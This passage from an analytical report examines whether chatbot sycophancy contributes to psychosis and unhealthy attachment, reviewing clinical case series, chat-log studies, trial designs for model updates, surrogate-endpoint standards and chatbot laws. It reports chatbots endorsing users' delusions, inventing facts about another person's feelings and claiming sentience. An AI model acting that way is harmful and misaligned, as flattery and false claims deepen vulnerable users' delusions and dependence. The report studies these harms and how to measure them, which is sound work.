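| Search | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings | AI-related words, then a diagnosis of psychosis |
| Definition of a case | Chatbot use may have contributed to any psychiatric symptom | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
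| Cases | 38 (0.07%), including 11 with delusions | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately and settled any disagreements by discussion. Besides the 11 patients with delusions, they found 6 whose chatbot use may have contributed to suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

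The Vanderbilt researchers also read the notes their search found. Lee reports that 73 patients remained after the search and review. These were the 28 cases, 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 who used chatbots in everyday ways.

Neither percentage measures the risk of using a chatbot. The denominators include patients who never used one and leave out users who never saw a psychiatrist. Doctors also didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so a patient was counted only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. The true number of cases among these patients could be several times higher. But a note that mentions a chatbot and a delusion doesn't prove that one affected the other, and the Danish researchers counted any case in which a harmful effect was possible.

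Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, and 3 of the 17 everyday users (18%). This suggests that people whose psychosis is just beginning are especially vulnerable, which the researchers also believe. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about experiences they find confusing.

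But the groups are small, and 61% of cases doesn't establish a high risk for first-episode patients. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many first-episode patients used chatbots and did not get worse. First-episode patients tend to be younger than other patients with psychosis and may simply use chatbots more. Still, a safeguard that relies on users disclosing a diagnosis would miss many people in a first episode, because they don't have one yet.

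Psychiatric News also reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which the researchers link to that model's sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also appear if more patients were using chatbots by then, or if more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis" and asked about it. The records do not measure how sycophantic each patient's chatbot was.

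Both studies contain much less evidence about attachment than about delusion. Researchers can search clinical records for a diagnosis of psychosis, but a doctor may never write down that a patient is neglecting friends for a chatbot. In the chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues, 15 of the 19 people sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in the chatbot, and 16 sent at least five about feeling isolated. These people had also become deluded, so their messages reveal little about users who become harmfully attached without losing touch with reality.

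### Whether the illness would have occurred anyway

Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots cause much psychosis. On one view, a chatbot mostly supplies the theme of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Mehta and colleagues describe this view and note that radio and television also shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. As early as 1919, patients were describing machines that controlled them. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it fit this view well, since talking to a chatbot can't have caused their delusions if they never used one.

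John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading about the problem in the news. Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) reports that they did not arrive. This is good evidence against an epidemic but compatible with a rare harm. At Vanderbilt's rate, a service with 1,000 mental health patients would record an average of about 0.13 cases over more than three years. A psychosis clinic would record more on average, but it could still easily see none.

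The main reply is that a chatbot, unlike a television, can agree with a new belief, add details and suggest what to do next, at any hour and for weeks. Østergaard, who led the Danish study, argues in Aarhus University's summary that chatbots' tendency to validate users is obviously a problem for someone who has a delusion or is developing one. The student's case is evidence against the claim that only people with an existing illness are affected, but it is a single case and its cause is uncertain.

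The feedback loop in the chat logs also suggests that chatbots have some influence on users' delusions. Mehta and colleagues estimate that the chatbot's earlier endorsements of delusions raised the odds of the user endorsing one in the next message by about 46% on average.

Something outside the conversation, such as a run of sleepless nights, could also explain the pattern. The labels may also have exaggerated the influence, because the language model that labelled each user message was also given the messages just before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot might have led the model to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional too.

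The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Using a rating system that has not been clinically validated, the Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases (64%) and had triggered new ones in only 3. The result supports the sceptics' view that chatbots rarely start a psychosis, but contradicts the further suggestion that they make no difference. Even if a person would have become ill anyway, a chatbot that agrees with him may cause a dependence harm by prolonging the illness, strengthening his belief or leading him to act on it sooner.

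The evidence so far makes amplification plausible but does not prove it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the case reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Even if chatbots do, behaviors other than sycophancy might be responsible. The girl's chatbot invented facts about another person's feelings, and nearly all the chatbots in the logs claimed or implied that they were sentient.

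### Counting cases over time

If less sycophantic models prevented harm, new cases should fall after one replaced an older model. None of these sources provides a reliable count that could show this. The Danish series ended in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's estimates cover far more people, but only one point in time. The chat logs contain some conversations with GPT-5, but Moore and colleagues did not have enough data to compare it with GPT-4o.

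The Vanderbilt records continue for eight months after the change to GPT-5, but they contain too few cases to reliably detect even a halving of risk. There were 24 cases in the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, or about one a month. At that rate, we would expect about eight cases in the eight months after the change, or about four if GPT-5 had halved the risk. But even if the risk had not changed, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing four or fewer. Detecting a halving reliably would take about 46 cases in the period before the change, which means combining records from roughly six centres of this size.

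Reporting bias is a more serious problem than small numbers, because adding hospitals would not remove it. The number of recorded cases is

recorded cases = true cases × share that doctors notice and write down

Suppose true cases fell from 100 a year to 50 after a model change, while publicity about AI psychosis raised the share recorded from 10% to 30%. Recorded cases would rise from 10 to 15, although the harm had halved. Conversely, if doctors lost interest in the subject after press coverage faded, recorded cases would fall even if the new model was no safer.

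The Danish data probably contain some of this bias. Notes mentioning potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over time, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the increase. He also thinks the study found only a small share of cases.

Counts based on news coverage depend even more on publicity. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is the entry for the Danish study in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry is dated February 2026, eight months after the last patient record in the study, and covers all 38 patients at once. It also says that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health, which the researchers explicitly did not claim. A monthly plot of these entries would show when studies and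 stories came out, and a reader could easily mistake a month with little coverage for the effect of a safer model.

Clinics could reduce the bias by asking every new patient with psychosis the same questions from a fixed date. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians ask which models patients use, how often, for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. If clinics kept asking the same share of patients, changes in doctors' attention would be a much less likely explanation for a fall in cases after a model change. Clinics would also need to record when symptoms began, since a patient who arrives in October may have become ill while using a model that the company replaced in August.

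## Study designs that could validate or refute the benchmarks

If clinics asked every new patient the same questions about chatbots, researchers would have a more consistent count of cases. But a fall in that count after a model change could still have another cause, such as a change in who uses chatbots. A company can rule this out by randomly choosing which users get the new model first. If it did this for many updates, recorded each version's sycophancy score beforehand and tracked what happened to users, researchers would have the kind of data that validated viral load and blood pressure as surrogate endpoints.

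### A randomised trial of one update

Before the release, the company scores the old and new versions on the same benchmarks, with the same test conversations and judge model, and deposits the results with an outside body. Sycophancy benchmarks often give conflicting results, so a company that chose one after seeing the outcomes could probably find one that matched them. Human raters also label a sample of replies from both versions, in case the judge model is less accurate on one of them.

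The company then randomly assigns users to a version, and researchers follow everyone in both groups, including people who stop using the chatbot. If an update led the most attached users to switch to a more flattering competitor, excluding them from the results could make the update appear to reduce dependence even if it hadn't.

A staggered rollout is the easiest way to do this. Suppose the company moves a random tenth of its users to the new version each week for ten weeks. Halfway through, researchers can compare the half who have switched with the half who haven't. Both halves go through the same news events, exam season and holidays, so these can't explain a difference between them. The comparison ends when the last group switches, so this design suits changes that appear within weeks, such as worse sleep, but not friendships that lapse over a year.

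For slower harms, the company can run a long-term holdout, keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for a year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 1% would be about 8 million people. If the company releases four more updates during the year, the holdout measures the combined effect of all five. The company could instead randomise a setting that persists across models. For a year, one group would get an extra instruction against flattery with every model they used, and the other group would not. ACCORD similarly compared two treatment strategies while doctors chose and changed the drugs.

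### How many users a trial needs

The number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of users who have the outcome with the old version and p₂ is the share with the new one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size.

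OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania can serve as the base rate. A 20% fall would bring it to 0.056%, so

n = 7.84 × (0.0006995 + 0.0005597) / 0.00014² ≈ 504,000

The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes and for a larger fall.

| Outcome | Rate with the old version | Users per group, 20% fall | Users per group, 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
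| Signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% | 235,000 | 31,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 504,000 | 67,000 |
| An event in 1 in 10,000 users | 0.01% | 3.5 million | 470,000 |
| An event in 1 in 100,000 users | 0.001% | 35 million | 4.7 million |

For rare outcomes and a 20% fall, the formula simplifies to about 353/p₁, so the group with the old version has to be large enough to produce about 353 cases, however rare the outcome is.

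These figures are probably too low for a real trial. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the worrying conversations. If half of the flagged users were false alarms, a 20% fall in real cases would appear as a 10% fall in flagged users, and the trial would need about 2.1 million users per group instead of 504,000. People who were already ill when the trial began would dilute the effect in the same way, unless the update helped them recover. Researchers could reduce this problem by excluding anyone who showed signs beforehand and analysing them separately.

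Recruiting people at higher risk would allow a smaller trial. If the heaviest users had ten times the average rate of psychosis or mania, about 50,000 of them per group would be enough. The result might not apply to lighter users, but the trial would still cover many of the people likely to be harmed.

Only a few companies could run the larger trials. Two groups of 504,000 people each would include about one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025, and two groups of 35 million each would include about one in eleven. The largest experiment on chatbot users described earlier, the French trial of daily conversations, had 12,365 participants. University researchers could still design a trial, hold the outcome data and publish the analysis, so that the company would not be evaluating its own product. Smaller companies could follow a common protocol and pool their results.

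### Why signs of illness in a chat are a poor outcome

OpenAI's figures count people whose messages suggest illness, and a chatbot's behaviour affects what people write to it, so the figures can fall without anyone getting better. Suppose that 70 in every 100,000 users are deluded, whichever version they use. The old version shows interest in their theories, so all 70 write about them. The new version questions the theories, and 14 users stop mentioning them or take them to another chatbot. Signs of delusion then fall from 70 to 56 per 100,000, which is the 20% fall that the trial was designed to detect.

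The error could also make a safer version look worse. If a chatbot asked worried users how they had been sleeping, more of them would mention sleepless nights, which a classifier might count as signs of mania. Adding users to the study would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

A similar problem arises in medicine when researchers want to use an AI model's prediction in place of an outcome. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, give the example of a model that predicts heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The prediction can replace heart failure as the outcome in a treatment study only if the recording reflects how the treatment works. Researchers can't test that assumption without observing outcomes. When it is doubtful, Dean and colleagues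 observe the outcome in a small sample of patients and use it to estimate and correct the predictions' error.

A chatbot company could likewise look for signs in everyone's chats and have clinicians interview a random sample from each group. This would work well for common outcomes such as loneliness but would be imprecise for delusions. In the example above, 14 cases go undetected among 100,000 users of the new version, so 10,000 interviews would find only one or two of them.

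### Trajectories, surveys and clinical surveillance

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, April 2026) sets out a research agenda for measuring people as well as transcripts. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different mental states, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say the least.

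Morrin and colleagues first propose that testers score every turn of a conversation and report when the first warning sign appears, whether the user's certainty grows and whether the chatbot corrects a contradiction when challenged. Many tests grade only the final reply, so a chatbot that suggests a doctor on the third turn can get the same mark as one that endorses a delusion for forty turns before doing so. They borrow methods from psychotherapy research, in which analysts code transcripts for particular behaviours and relate them to how patients do later. They also want testers to check short tests against much longer conversations, because harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. Scores for whole conversations would probably be better surrogates than final-reply scores, but they would need the same validation.

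The second proposal is to measure proximal outcomes. After a conversation, researchers would ask people how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They would then find out how people slept that night and what they did afterwards. In a company's trial, an outside group could ask a random sample of users these questions, along with others about time with friends and missed obligations. The group should contact people outside the app, because a survey inside it would miss anyone who had left, and the chatbot's tone might influence the answers.

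Morrin and colleagues also propose clinical surveillance to move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians would file short reports of episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and patients could donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link these to health records that show hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, changes in medication and self-harm.

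Surveillance alone would produce better case reports, but press coverage may still change how many cases doctors record. Surveillance would be much more informative if users were randomly assigned to chatbot versions. If doctors didn't know which version a patient used, press coverage would change the number of recorded cases equally in both groups. Even if doctors recorded only one case in ten, the comparison between the groups would still be fair, though it would require ten times as many users.

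People who join the surveillance scheme could also take part in supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is or how it ends a worrying conversation. Many chatbots end conversations abruptly when certain topics come up. Morrin and colleagues question this because early or imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes, although they accept that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Supervised experiments would provide evidence about vulnerable people, whom existing trials mostly leave out. They would be too small to measure effects on hospital admissions, so their main outcomes would be proximal.

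Morrin and colleagues offer this as an agenda and report no new data. They expect some of the measures to be harder to use with teenagers, people with severe mental illness and people with cognitive impairment.

### Repeating the trial over many updates

Establishing even a strong relationship between the score and the harm would take trials of many updates. Suppose that over 20 updates, the effects on the score and the effects on harm have a correlation of 0.8, which is a trial-level R-squared of 0.64. The 95% confidence interval for R-squared would run from about 0.31 to 0.84, even with no measurement error. With 50 updates it would run from 0.45 to 0.78. A company would take years to release 50 new models, but it also changes system prompts and training methods, and it could test several changes at once on different users. Researchers should analyse each kind of change separately, which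 increases the number of trials they need. Larger trials would also help, because they reduce the measurement error that makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

The choice of updates matters as much as their number. A company would rarely release an update that had failed its sycophancy tests, so its records would mostly contain updates that had passed. Schultzberg shows that his correction for noise can fail badly on such records. In one example, a true R-squared of 0.6 appeared as 1 because the records included only changes with an above-average measured effect on the score. To avoid this, the series should include changes that leave the score unchanged or slightly worse, such as new memory features that the company would have released anyway.

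Once a score has passed, a company could release most updates based on the score alone but keep running outcome trials on a random share of them. These audits need not delay a release, because the company only has to withhold the update from a small group of users. In Schultzberg's simulation of a score that stopped predicting benefits, auditing 40% of the otherwise untested releases detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four rounds of releases. Detection took about 27 audited releases, however, and the outcomes were product metrics that a company can measure quickly. If harms took a year to appear in each audit, a company could rely on a broken score for a long time.

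### Results that would refute a score

Researchers should state in advance what would count as failure. The clearest failure would be a surrogate paradox, in which several updates substantially lowered the sycophancy score but more users became harmfully attached or deluded. One such update would be enough to show that the score can't be trusted for similar changes, even if it worked for others.

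A score would also fail if changes in it did not predict changes in harm. For example, researchers could agree to reject a score if the upper end of the confidence interval for R-squared was below 0.3 after 50 updates and a correction for measurement error. A score with a higher R-squared could still be useless in practice if only an implausibly large improvement would predict a benefit.

One trial that found no difference would not be enough to show that the update had no effect. With 504,000 users per group, if the measured rate of psychosis or mania did not change, the 95% confidence interval would be about −15% to +15%, so the update might still have prevented one case in seven. Narrowing the interval to about ±5% would take 5 million users per group. So it is harder to show that a score improvement did nothing than to show that it had a large benefit.

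The results might also differ between harms. For example, how often a chatbot accepts a user's framing could predict delusions but not attachment. Six benchmark scores and two harms give twelve relationships to test, and one could easily look strong by chance, so researchers should name the most important one before they begin.

### Ethics, privacy and short-lived models

In these trials, the company randomises only the order in which people receive an update it already plans to release, so the comparison group keeps its existing chatbot in the meantime. The trials therefore don't require making a chatbot more flattering to see who becomes ill, which would be hard to defend.

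This defence gets weaker as evidence of danger accumulates. Once OpenAI's staff had recognised how the April 2025 version of GPT-4o behaved, they could not reasonably have kept a random group of users on it for a year. An independent board should therefore review outcomes during the trial and be able to stop it, as happened with torcetrapib. People in crisis should also get the same help in both groups, even though this will make the groups' outcomes more alike.

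Linking chatbot accounts to medical records needs explicit consent. Researchers should ask for it before assigning people to a chatbot version, so that the version can't affect who agrees. Because many users may not agree, the trial may be too small to detect changes in rare events. If 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users agreed, the trial would have 40 million people. Detecting a 20% fall in an event that affects 1 in 100,000 people takes about 70 million across both groups, but 40 million would be enough for an event twice as common.

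Morrin and colleagues recommend using as little data as possible, storing identifiers separately and analysing the data only in secure research environments. The company could send a research centre a coded identifier for each consenting user, along with the chatbot version that user was assigned. The health service would send diagnoses under the same codes, and the centre would publish only totals. This would keep diagnoses from the company and conversations from the health service. Researchers would need transcripts only from people who chose to donate them.

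A company may replace a model before a year-long trial of it ends. The trial would still be useful because it could show how changes in a score relate to changes in harm, and that relationship may hold for similar updates later. It might not hold if chatbots changed in some new way. For instance, evidence from text conversations might not apply to a voice companion that remembers years of conversations.

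The trials also don't require a company to withhold an update from most users. If the update scores well on the benchmark, the company can release it to 99% of users and compare them with the remaining 1% to test whether the better score predicted less harm.

### Acting before there is proof

Drug regulators often have to act on a surrogate that researchers haven't fully validated. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three levels of evidence. A *candidate* surrogate endpoint is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* one has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. A *validated* one has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit, as with systolic blood pressure and stroke. The FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals between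 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate.

According to Ge and colleagues, the FDA publishes no statistical threshold for these levels. They describe the rule one research team used when it proposed a measure of remaining cancer cells as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The team estimated trial-level R-squared in two ways. To call the surrogate validated, it required one estimate above 0.8, neither below 0.7, and a lower confidence limit above 0.6. The "reasonably likely" level required a lower limit above 0.5. The invented series of 20 chatbot updates, with an R-squared of 0.64, would fail both trial-level tests.

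A sycophancy score would be a candidate surrogate endpoint under the FDA's definitions. A company could argue that it is a "reasonably likely" one by citing the feedback loop in the formal models and the experiments in which flattery changed people's judgement. The company would have trouble providing epidemiological evidence, because researchers have not compared people who became ill with similar users who stayed well.

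Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, covers a study of 46 such approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years.

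The 43% and the 63% differ partly because the FDA often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. Liu and Kesselheim's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* examined 48 conversions to regular approval. Only 19 relied on evidence that patients lived longer. Another 21 relied on how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, and 7 on how many patients' tumours responded to the drug. The FDA granted the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

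Early approval did help some patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs during the period of early access and together gained about 76,000 years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. But only 45% of these patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to lengthen life, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn.

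This record suggests that a chatbot's outcome trial should start before release, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when they had begun them before approval. The trial should also have a deadline, and its main outcome should be something that happens to users. OpenAI followed its offline tests with a measurement of replies in production traffic and found that the model's behaviour had improved in use, but this measurement was also a surrogate because it assessed the replies and not what happened to users.

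A company can reasonably release a less flattering chatbot on less evidence than it would need to claim that the chatbot protects people from delusion or dependence. Users mostly lose some praise, whereas patients who take a new cancer drug accept its side effects in the hope of a benefit. The company can also reverse the update within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Legal requirements and company plans for outcome data

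Most of the new chatbot laws regulate what companies do and require little reporting on what happens to users. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* listed 16 enacted state laws in the summer of 2026. It sorted them by duties such as risk assessments, independent audits, public reports and chatbot testing, but had no category for data on users' health. Washington's HB 2225 was the only enacted law it marked as addressing sycophancy.

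California's SB 243 will require companion chatbot operators to report once a year from July 2027. Under the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), each report must give the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services and its procedures on suicidal thoughts. The report may include "only the information listed", so operators can't include outcomes even if they have them. A rise in referrals could mean either that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress.

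California's legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, presents it as the most comprehensive US protection for children who use chatbots. According to CalMatters' summary of one version of the bill, operators would have to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and independent auditors would check compliance. The assessment would include the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the bill covers. That wording seems to let companies rely on benchmark scores. If so, the law would make the surrogate more important without testing it.

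A bill in Congress comes closer to requiring outcome data. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 29 June 2026, would have the Department of Health and Human Services run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). An earlier, separate bill had proposed a similar study of outcomes including loneliness, isolation, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, according to PolicyRisk. EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* described the KIDS Act's prospects in the Senate as uncertain.

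Such a study would measure the right things, but following children over time would not by itself show whether less sycophantic models were safer. For that, companies would have to randomise their updates and tell the researchers which version each child had used. Another part of the package might complicate such a trial. According to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, it would ban product research on people under 17 unless the sole purpose was to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety. A trial that measured only harm should be allowed, but one that also measured an update's effect on engagement might not be.

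Companies could collect the data without a law requiring it. OpenAI's published process for sensitive conversations includes user research and continued measurement after release, but no commitment to track users' health or relationships.
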